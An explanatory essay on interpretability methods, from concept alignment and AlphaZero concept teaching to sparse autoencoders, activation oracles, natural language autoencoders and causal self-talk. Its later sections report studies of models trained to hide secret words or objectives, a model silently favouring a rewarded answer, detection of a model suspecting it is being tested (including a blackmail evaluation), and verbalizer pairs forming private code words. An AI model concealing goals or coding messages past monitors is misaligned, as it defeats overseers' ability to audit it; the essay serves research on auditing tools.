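The Othello case suggests a test for whether people can read a state, which Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, make precise. Imagine that a person has a knob for each concept they understand, such as an object's colour or size. Turning a knob changes that property of the input and leaves the others alone, while the person watches the network's states. Marconato and colleagues call the states *aligned* with the person's concepts if two conditions hold:

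- Each state that is supposed to be readable depends on only one of the knobs.
- As the person turns that knob up, the state consistently rises or consistently falls, on average.

The person can then give the state the same name as the knob. Suppose one person has knobs for a disc's colour and for whose turn it is. Both knobs affect Othello-GPT's "mine" direction, so the first condition fails. A second person has knobs for who owns the disc and for whose turn it is. Only the ownership knob affects the direction, so both conditions hold. Only the second person can read the network directly, even though it is the same network in both cases. In the superposition example, the first condition fails for the first unit if a person's concepts are Arabic, dates and bridges, since all three affect that unit.

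The second condition matters because a unit can depend on a single concept and still be hard to read. Suppose a unit responds only to temperature, but its value is 5 at 10 degrees, 1 at 20 degrees and 3 at 30 degrees. Someone watching it would struggle to say what a higher value meant.

Readability also depends on the reader. Marconato and colleagues note that "intraepithelial" may be an essential concept for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. Even if a state aligns perfectly with a human concept, the network may never use it.

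### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Every Othello player already knows the difference between their own discs and their opponent's, so researchers only had to choose the right familiar concept. A network that plays better than any human may use concepts that no human has. AlphaZero is a good test case because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts, so at least some of its concepts are familiar to people.

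*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible sequences of moves. In each position, the researchers compared the network's activations along AlphaZero's preferred line of play with those along inferior lines. They looked for a direction, with as few nonzero entries as possible, along which the preferred line scored at least as high as the inferior lines at every step, or at least as low if the plan was to avoid something. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

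They then filtered these candidate concepts by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checking whether it improved on new positions involving the same concept. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1 percent of the rest, because activations from human games could describe them as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and then tried new positions involving the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

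| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51 after studying the concepts. Of the 13 concepts, scores improved on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In a position illustrating one concept, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king and makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

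The study's earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also describes a failure with the concept of using extra space on the board instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such position before studying the concept, but missed AlphaZero's move in another afterwards.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each stage used only about four positions per concept, and no comparison group of grandmasters studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may partly have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The filters also selected concepts that seemed teachable, so we can't infer from the results what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

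The grandmasters also did not end up with an explanation they could pass on in words. They saw examples without labels, and Schut and colleagues say the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. Someone who has learned to find AlphaZero's moves may still be unable to say what the positions have in common.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words for such concepts. They argue that a good word has a useful level of detail, between an exact record of a network's activations and a vague summary of its behaviour, and that people can combine it with words they already have. New words can also help people avoid wishful interpretation. For example, researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling its concept "machine sentiment" would remind people that it might differ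 from what they mean by sentiment.

Hewitt and colleagues agree that long descriptions in existing words might stand in for missing words, but think this would make communication too cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one each time, and could not form words like "houseboat". They also disagree that larger models will come to share our concepts, because they think systems with superhuman abilities are more likely to widen the gap.

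Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. Every word has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. The researchers put the new word into prompts and train only its embedding, so that the model gives the kind of answer they want. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so the model responds to prompts without the word exactly as before.

In one test, the model had to find a secret number from 1 to 9 by repeated guessing. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and even after 100 guesses its chance of success was only about 20 percent. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied. But diversity is a human concept, so people used the word to teach the model something and learned little about the model's own concepts.

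For the other direction, the researchers trained a word on answers that the model had rated highly. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, the model rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The opposite request sometimes produced refusals, which were often among the lowest-rated answers.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts. On average, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of a new word that produced one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of a different model,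 Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. So even a familiar English word can affect models in ways that few people would predict.

These new words are useful for steering a network's behaviour, but they don't directly translate its states. Training finds an input that produces certain answers, without showing which activations represent the concept when nobody uses the word. People still have to learn what the word means from examples, much as the grandmasters did.

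### Readable states and states about the world

As Roy and colleagues use the word, grounding concerns an explanation's readers, but philosophers often use it for the connection between a system's states and what those states are about. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that only relates them to other symbols. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Mollo and Millière extended the problem to language models, whose states are lists of numbers, and argued that the central issue is whether those states refer to things in the world.

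In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that the states of language models can represent the world even though the models only receive text. They consider several philosophical conditions for representation, two of which resemble Harding's first two. Othello-GPT is one of their main examples.

Whether a state refers to something and whether people can read it are separate questions. If AlphaZero's states referred to features of chess positions, they did so before any grandmaster studied them. Someone could also use the label "mine" to predict Othello-GPT's moves while doubting that its states refer to anything, since a program generated its training games and there was never a physical board. For an explanation, a familiar label that correctly predicts what interventions do matters more than reference. Reference matters more if the explanation is supposed to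 tell us what the network takes to be true.

### Are there clean features to find?

The obstacles so far are problems of translation only if every state stands for some feature whose direction and name people can find. The evidence for that assumption is weaker than it may look. The toy models of superposition contain clean features because researchers built the training data out of them. Othello-GPT learned clean features by itself, but it only had to model a board with 64 squares and exact rules.

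It is also unclear what would count as a complete list of features. A network that reads playing cards might have 4 features for suits and 13 for ranks, or one for each of the 52 cards. Both lists fully describe every card. To choose between them, researchers would have to find out whether later layers use suit and rank separately, so they can't compile the list first and work out the computation afterwards. Some internal states may also make sense only as steps in a procedure. For example, the 1 that people carry in long addition means little to someone who doesn't know the method.

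Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that networks often capture real regularities, but that their representations are often "misaligned with the target domain's natural variables". On this view, a network's competence is often spread over many fragments that each work in a limited range of cases. This resembles Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis about fractured representations. Nanda and colleagues' results for late Othello positions would fit Freeborn's description if the network does use shortcuts there.

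Some of what a network has learned may not appear in its activations. Othello-GPT almost never breaks the rule that a move must trap an opponent's disc, but no activation has to represent that rule. The rule may exist only in how the weights turn a board state into a set of moves. Philosophers call such knowledge tacit, and some of it seems unavoidable. If a system had to consult a stored rule before doing anything, it would need another rule for applying the first, and so on without end. A complete dictionary of Othello-GPT's activations could therefore describe every position correctly but omit the rules of the game.

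## How far can tools that turn activations into words be trusted?

Turning activations into words gives people an explanation they can read, but the words, unlike the activations, did not produce the output. Someone therefore has to show separately that the words describe the activations correctly. Rudin raised the same concern about any model that explains another model, and Roy and colleagues rated decoders lower for this reason in 2022.

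Decoders have improved a lot since then, mainly because researchers now build them from language models. A verbalizer is a language model that turns the activations of another model, called the target, into text. Verbalizers produce fluent text whether or not it is true. A fluent but false statement about an input or an internal state is called a confabulation.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that Munigety used to find name features in GPT-2, keep the arithmetic separate from the words. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into an internal code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers, but training penalises using more than a few entries at once. Each entry has its own direction in activation space. To rebuild the activation, the autoencoder multiplies each entry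 by its direction and adds up the results.

The two-unit network in the previous section represented Arabic text with the direction (1, 0), dates with (−0.5, 0.87) and bridges with (−0.5, −0.87). A sparse autoencoder that had learned these directions could rewrite the activations (−1, 0) as one date plus one bridge, because those two directions add up to (−1, 0). It would still miss all three features when they occur together, because their directions add up to (0, 0) and the sparsest code for (0, 0) has no active entries.

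This training rewards accurate reconstruction from few entries, whether or not people can interpret the resulting directions. It doesn't produce any words, so a person or a language model names each direction afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes. Researchers then score the name by how well it predicts where the direction will be active in other text. A name can score well because it describes something that only correlates with what the direction does, and it may then fail on different data.

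Researchers can test a feature's label by changing the feature and seeing how the model's answer changes. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature they had labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features belonged to a second network that imitated the model, but the changed answer came from the model itself, so the test would probably have exposed a wrong label. This kind of test takes a lot of human effort for each prompt, which is a large part of why tools that simply write out an answer are appealing.

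### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started with a copy of the target and gave it prompts that contain a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the oracle adds the target's activation v to its own activation h, after rescaling v to the length of h:

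h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. Rescaling v = (0, 20) to that length gives (0, 5), and adding this to h gives (3, 9). Starting with v = (0, 2) gives the same result, because rescaling keeps only the direction of v.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions the target had received, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In others, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

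The most interesting tests concern information that never appears in the text. One test used 20 models that had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Another test used models that followed instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt, and the oracle's lead was smaller, at 59 percent against 52. The oracle had never been trained on activations from any of these altered models, so some of what it learned carries over to new ones.

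But the oracle is wrong 79 percent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often guesses wrongly, was not trained to express doubt, and does not show how it reached an answer.

### Natural language autoencoders

A researcher who questions an oracle must already suspect something, and the question can suggest a wrong answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. It works like an ordinary autoencoder, except that the internal code is English text.

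1. The target reads some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer, a modified copy of the target, receives h in the place where a word's embedding would normally go. It writes four or five short snippets, z.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads z without seeing h or the original text. It outputs a list of numbers, ĥ.
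4. Training adjusts both copies to make ĥ closer to h.

The quantity that training reduces is the average squared distance between the two:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through the text it samples. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

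Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained. They divide the loss by the average squared distance of activations from their mean, then subtract the result from 1. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. For example, if the average squared distance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Training works poorly from unmodified copies, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the beginning of a text and summarize what a language model would be "thinking" about at that point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After the warm start alone,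 the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The verbalizer reached roughly half of the final score after learning only to imitate summaries that a model had guessed without access to any activations. The style of those summaries persisted through the rest of training, and some of their assumptions about what language models attend to may have persisted too.

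### Identifying an activation without describing it

The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text turned into gibberish while the variance explained went up. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* mainly objects that successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly.

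The symmetry detector takes strings of six digits, and its hidden states are close to (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). Suppose a verbalizer describes the first state as "a bridge", the second as "a date" and the third as "Arabic text". A reconstructor can learn this scheme and recover the hidden state almost perfectly, even though the descriptions are wrong.

Real verbalizers are much better than this, but their results show the same gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev concluded that the retrieval score mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

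Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two copies had developed a hidden code. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies on what the words mean rather than on odd patterns in the wording. But it doesn't rule out the bridge scheme, because a reconstructor that can process French can use "un pont" just as well.

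### Editing a rabbit into a mouse

A more demanding test is to change an explanation and see what the target model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times, before the model had written any of the second line.

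The researchers edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

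This shows that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme and that the reconstructor can turn a change of words into a suitable change of activation. It is weaker evidence about the verbalizer. The researchers computed the added direction from two texts, one about rabbits and one about mice, and that direction might have pushed the model towards mice whatever the original activation contained. A stricter test is to replace the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 with a verbalizer trained at the layer where earlier work had found the planning.

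In a second experiment, the edit did not contain the desired answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change to the activation. The researchers take this as evidence that the explanation captures what the model believes about the reward.

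*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests more cautiously that the added direction may simply carry the content of the edit, so that the model responds as it would to a prompt that mentions a penalty. In that case, the state is causally connected to the choice, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of output. The behaviour is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

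### True themes and false details

Verbalizers make many statements about the text the target was reading, which people can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract these claims from the explanations and judge each one against the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

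True claims were also more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to identify individual false claims.

During training, the share of false claims in the explanations stayed roughly flat, while the variance explained rose and the writing got worse. Scores improved on five tests of whether the explanations contained known information, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, for example, Opus 4.6's verbalizer went from 83 to 86 percent.

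The error rates apply only to claims about the text. When a verbalizer produces the claim that the model suspects a trick, we have nothing to check it against. It seems reasonable to trust repeated themes more than isolated details in these claims too, but nobody has shown that this pattern carries over from claims that can be checked.

### Answering from the text alone

A correct explanation can still be useless if the same facts are obvious from the input. To check for this, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared two earlier verbalizers, LIT and Patchscopes, with the same language model answering from the input text and the question, without the activations. LIT, from which activation oracles were developed, learned to answer questions from a whole layer's activations. Patchscopes puts a single activation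 into a model without extra training. The tests covered facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The table gives the proportion of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

| Language model | LIT | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Reading the activations therefore gave no advantage on average. A verbalizer could have scored this well by recovering the input and answering from its own general knowledge. To test whether that was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama3's activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama3 answer from the reconstruction. With a whole layer's activations available, this method came close to LIT or beat it on most of the six categories.

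To test cases where the target has information the verbalizer lacks, they then invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained only the target on these people's biographies. Neither verbalizer answered any question correctly. In another version, they used real attributes but shuffled them so that they no longer fitted the stereotypes suggested by people's names. The verbalizer's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned.

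The reverse case is more worrying, because verbalizers trained on the invented biographies still gave the "right" answers 12 to 50 percent of the time when the target had not been trained on them. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of these may have been lucky guesses. Even so, the answers could only have come from the verbalizer.

Li and colleagues tested models of about 8 billion parameters, mostly on question answering, and newer tools do somewhat better. In their own version of the biography test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the target model only a person's name and asked their oracle for the person's attributes. The oracle was right about 14 percent of the time with open models and 35 percent with Claude Haiku 3.5. The secret-word tests also can't be solved by reconstructing the text, because the text never contains the word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences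 with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of each secret-keeping model and put the differences into words, which revealed the secret word for most of these models.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the question, the model was more accurate when given explanations of a few of its own activations than when given the text itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the information was in the text. The explanations brought out information that the small model had represented internally but could not report.

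That makes the choice of baseline important. Comparing a verbalizer with the target model given only the input tests whether the verbalizer reveals more than the target can report, while using a stronger model as the baseline tests whether an auditor needs the verbalizer at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all five of their tests, which they used only to compare one verbalizer with another. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a result that may be the most discouraging for anyone who wants to know why a model did something. Several tools of this kind, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

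### Flipping one claim at a time

The average reconstruction score provides little information about any particular sentence, so Dingeto (2026) tested claims individually in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. Using a publicly released verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B, he replaced one specific claim in an explanation with a false alternative and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. If the score fell by more than a set threshold, he counted the reconstruction as depending on that claim.

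The unedited explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet of 1,517 specific claims, the reconstruction detectably depended on only 4.2 percent with a threshold of 0.02, 2.1 percent with 0.05 and 1.6 percent with 0.10. A verbalizer could get nearly any one of its specific claims wrong with almost no effect on its score.

A true claim can also make no difference to the reconstruction, so the other 98 percent of the claims weren't necessarily false. The 2 percent is also a lower bound, because in a check with topics that the activations were known to contain, the method detected only 28 percent of them. Dingeto tried two language models as editors and rejected one because it often rewrote the surrounding text along with the claim, which made the apparent dependence about seven times larger.

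He also altered whole explanations to see what the score does depend on.

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | 89% |
| Hide words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide the words that carry the content | 4% |

The explanations clearly carry information, since hiding their content words destroys the score. But the score depends on the overall gist. Presumably an explanation about a purge at a Korean royal court leads to much the same reconstruction whichever king it names. Probes support this interpretation. At a single token, they recovered the gist about three times as well as specific facts, though they did poorly on both. Many of the details seem to be missing from the activation, so the verbalizer fills in plausible ones.

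### Private codes

In the released verbalizer, details mostly had no effect on the score. Dingeto found a different problem in small networks he trained on made-up stories. Each story follows a template that gives a name, a place and an object, then an activity and an ending. He recorded the activation after the object but before the activity, so it could not contain the activity or the ending.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer's explanation scored 0.94, but it described her at a market with a mirror, about to paint and then find a shell.

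| Claim | True of the story? | Fall in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The name is Mia | yes | 0.01 |
| She is at a market | no | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | no | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | no | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | no | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the only true one. "Market", "mirror" and "paint" worked as code words, much like "a bridge" in the symmetry detector example. The verbalizer and the reconstructor had trained together, so the verbalizer could use any word that the reconstructor responded to usefully.

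To confirm this, Dingeto gave the explanations to a second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. In the parts of the story that carried codes, the original reconstruction depended on 53 to 89 percent of the claims, while the second depended on only 8 to 23 percent. The second reconstruction still depended on true claims, so the second reconstructor was not simply worse. Codes appeared in all five runs with the standard training method. They have not turned up in a large verbalizer, and the paraphrase results suggest they aren't the main problem there, though a paraphrase would preserve a code word's meaning.

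Dingeto's own remedy, a method called RECAP, changes how the target model is trained instead of repairing the verbalizer.

### What a verbalizer leaves out

A verbalizer can also miss information that is in the activations, so auditors can't take a clean report as proof that a model is hiding nothing. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained activation oracles on models that were hiding a secret word. Training on a model made an oracle worse at naming that model's word.

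In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35 percent. A probe on the oracle's own activations could still find the word far more often than chance, so the information had reached the oracle but was lost before it answered. Undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers raised the word's probability again. With models that had learned to refuse all questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between oracles were smaller.

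These are artificial secrets in one small model, but an auditor would want the opposite order of results. Because the secret was present throughout the oracle's training, the oracle may have learned to ignore it.

Natural language autoencoders can also miss things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used theirs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They examined 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation mentioned a test. They flagged 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced such a suspicion. But in an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the tool detected less suspicion than the model had expressed in writing. Even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention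 it.

A verbalizer's output also depends on which layer it reads. In one altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective, the objective appeared in the output of a verbalizer trained on a layer just before the middle of the network, but not in the output of one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through. Bazzani and Mossing gave their verbalizer several layers at once, which helped with secret words that were easier to read early in the network.

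### Measuring an oracle's confidence

If verbalizers are often wrong, it would help to know when. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested several ways of estimating when an oracle's answer is wrong, using the secret-word task with four oracles and 6,000 answers for each method. Only the activations in the oracle's input differ between the 20 words, so without them it could be right at most one time in twenty.

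The simplest method is to ask the oracle how confident it is, from 0 to 100. A second is to ask the original question twenty times and count how often the most common answer comes up. A third is to calculate the probability the oracle assigns to each of the 20 candidate words, instead of letting it answer freely. The last three columns of the table give the probability that a correct answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

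| Oracle's base model | Correct, free answer | Correct, listed words | Stated confidence | Agreement over 20 answers | Listed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence an oracle states is not a useful guide to whether it is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was more confident on average when it was wrong. Agreement is a much better guide, and adjusting the method on five secret words with known answers was enough to make its percentages roughly match how often the oracle was right.

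Listing the candidates also made the answers much more accurate. Nearly all the wrong free answers contained none of the 20 words, and they were often generic, like "secret" or "password". The oracles therefore extract more information than their free answers contain. But the most reliable method can't be used to search for an unknown hidden goal, where it would be most useful, because the auditor has no list of candidates.

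### Attempts to reduce confabulation

Penalising false claims during training can reduce their number. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase to the training of a natural language autoencoder, using a language model to reward claims that the text supported and penalise claims that the text contradicted. The claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When the researchers applied the same rewards and penalties throughout a long training run, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, presumably because vague claims are seldom false.

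They also found that better reconstruction can make explanations less useful. Every test score improved early in training. Later, the explanations became less likely to mention how the model was solving a math problem or when a book was written, even though reconstruction was still improving. The loss rewards whatever helps rebuild the activation, which may not be the information an auditor needs.

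In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues used one model to try to rebuild the source text from a single activation, and a separate model to answer questions using only the rebuilt text. People can inspect that text before anyone draws conclusions from it. The researchers trained the first model to favor reconstructions that supported correct answers and kept the right names and numbers. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 17.1 percentage points higher than the best earlier method on the gist of a text and 9.3 points higher on details. On clinical summaries, it invented patient names far less often than verbalizers trained to answer questions.

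In the version with the largest gains, however, the proportion of badly repetitive outputs rose from 1.5 to 37 percent. The method also settles Li and colleagues' question by narrowing the goal to reporting what an activation retains of the input. Such reports are easy to check, but they don't explain what the target model does with that information.

Better training has so far helped activation oracles less. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made four improvements to the original recipe to reduce confabulated and vague answers. They found the resulting oracles considerably more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

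### Checks to ask for

A reader who meets a claim based on one of these tools can ask the following.

1. **Is the claim about the input?** If so, compare it with the text. If it is about the model's internal state, ask for the tool's error rate on claims of a similar kind that people could check.
2. **What does the same model answer from the text alone?** The tool should also do worse without the activation, or with one from an unrelated text.
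3. **Does the claim recur?** It should appear at several neighbouring tokens and in repeated samples. The tool's own statement of confidence doesn't count.
4. **Does the reconstruction depend on this particular claim?** It should get worse when somebody changes only that claim, including with a reconstructor that trained separately.
5. **Could the tool have found it?** Before treating silence as good news, researchers should show that the tool detects the same kind of thing where they have planted it, at the same layer.
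6. **Does changing the activation change the target's behaviour as the claim predicts?** A random change of the same size should not do the same.

A claim that passes the first four checks may still describe information that the target never uses. For example, Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer without harm. Only the sixth check tests whether the target uses the information. Few published claims pass all the checks, and requiring all of them would be excessive for an early hunch.

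Verbalizers have so far been useful in large part for producing such hunches. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, references to Russian appeared in the explanations long before the answer, and even before the user's one apparent cue, the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly referred to the language the model would switch to and rarely to any other.

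This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. They could confirm the fault by reading the data, without deciding whether the model had "believed" that the user was Russian.

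## Can a network report its own internal states?

A verbalizer describes a network from outside, and the network would behave the same if the description were false. Roy and colleagues propose a remedy called causal self-talk, in which they have a network describe its own state and then train it to act on the description.

### An agent that looks for ducks

Their agent moves through a simulated building with one middle room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains an identical duck with one of four made-up tags: dax, gavagai, kleeg or plork. An instruction such as "Collect a gavagai" determines which duck earns a reward. The agent can learn a duck's tag only by entering its room and looking at it. Touching any duck ends the trial, and the agent starts again in the middle room with a new instruction. One time in ten, the program shuffles the tags between trials. Otherwise the ducks keep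 their tags, so remembering which duck is where helps the agent find the right one.

The agent's memory is a list of activations that it updates at every step using the old memory and what it currently sees. Its movements depend on this memory. Roy and colleagues attached a decoder that turns the memory into a message about the ducks. In one version, the message gives a room for each of the four tags. In the other, it is a sentence giving the colour of the wanted duck's room. Training compares the messages with the ducks' true locations, so the messages use terms people already understand.

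A message has *correlational faithfulness* to the degree that the agent's behaviour fits it. To measure this, the researchers checked how much probability the message gave, when the agent was in the middle room, to the room the agent visited next. A message has *causal faithfulness* to the degree that changing it changes the behaviour to match. To test this, they inserted a message at the start of each trial that placed the wanted duck in a random room, and recorded how often the agent went there.

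An ordinary decoder can't have any causal faithfulness, even when its correlational faithfulness is high, because no connection runs from its message back to the agent.

### Why feeding the message back is not enough

The obvious repair is to feed each message into the next memory update. Roy and colleagues tried this and found causal faithfulness only slightly above chance. The problem is that the message contains only information already in the memory.

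Suppose an agent's memory holds a room number m, the message z repeats it, and the agent goes to room a·m + b·z. Since z = m, the agent goes to room (a + b)·m, which is right whenever a + b = 1. The table shows three such agents when the duck is in room 3.

| a | b | Normal | Message changed to 1 | Memory reset to 0 | Memory reset to 0, message changed to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
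| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

All three agents do equally well in normal conditions, so training does not favor the one that follows its message. Resetting the memory changes this, because with m at 0, only an agent with b = 1 still finds room 3.

Causal self-talk does the same to the real agent. At some points in training, the researchers replace the agent's current memory with its memory from the start of the episode, before it had seen any ducks, but keep the message decoded from the latest memory. The agent can make up for the lost memory only by using the message, so in effect it has to write messages that it could act on with only its starting memory.

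The three variants differ in what training demands after a reset.

| Variant | What the agent must do after a reset | Causal faithfulness with four-tag messages | With sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST-RL | keep earning rewards | much higher than without resets | large gain |
| CST-PD | choose the actions it would have chosen with its memory intact | much higher | moderate gain |
| CST-MR | rebuild the memory it lost | much higher | little or none |

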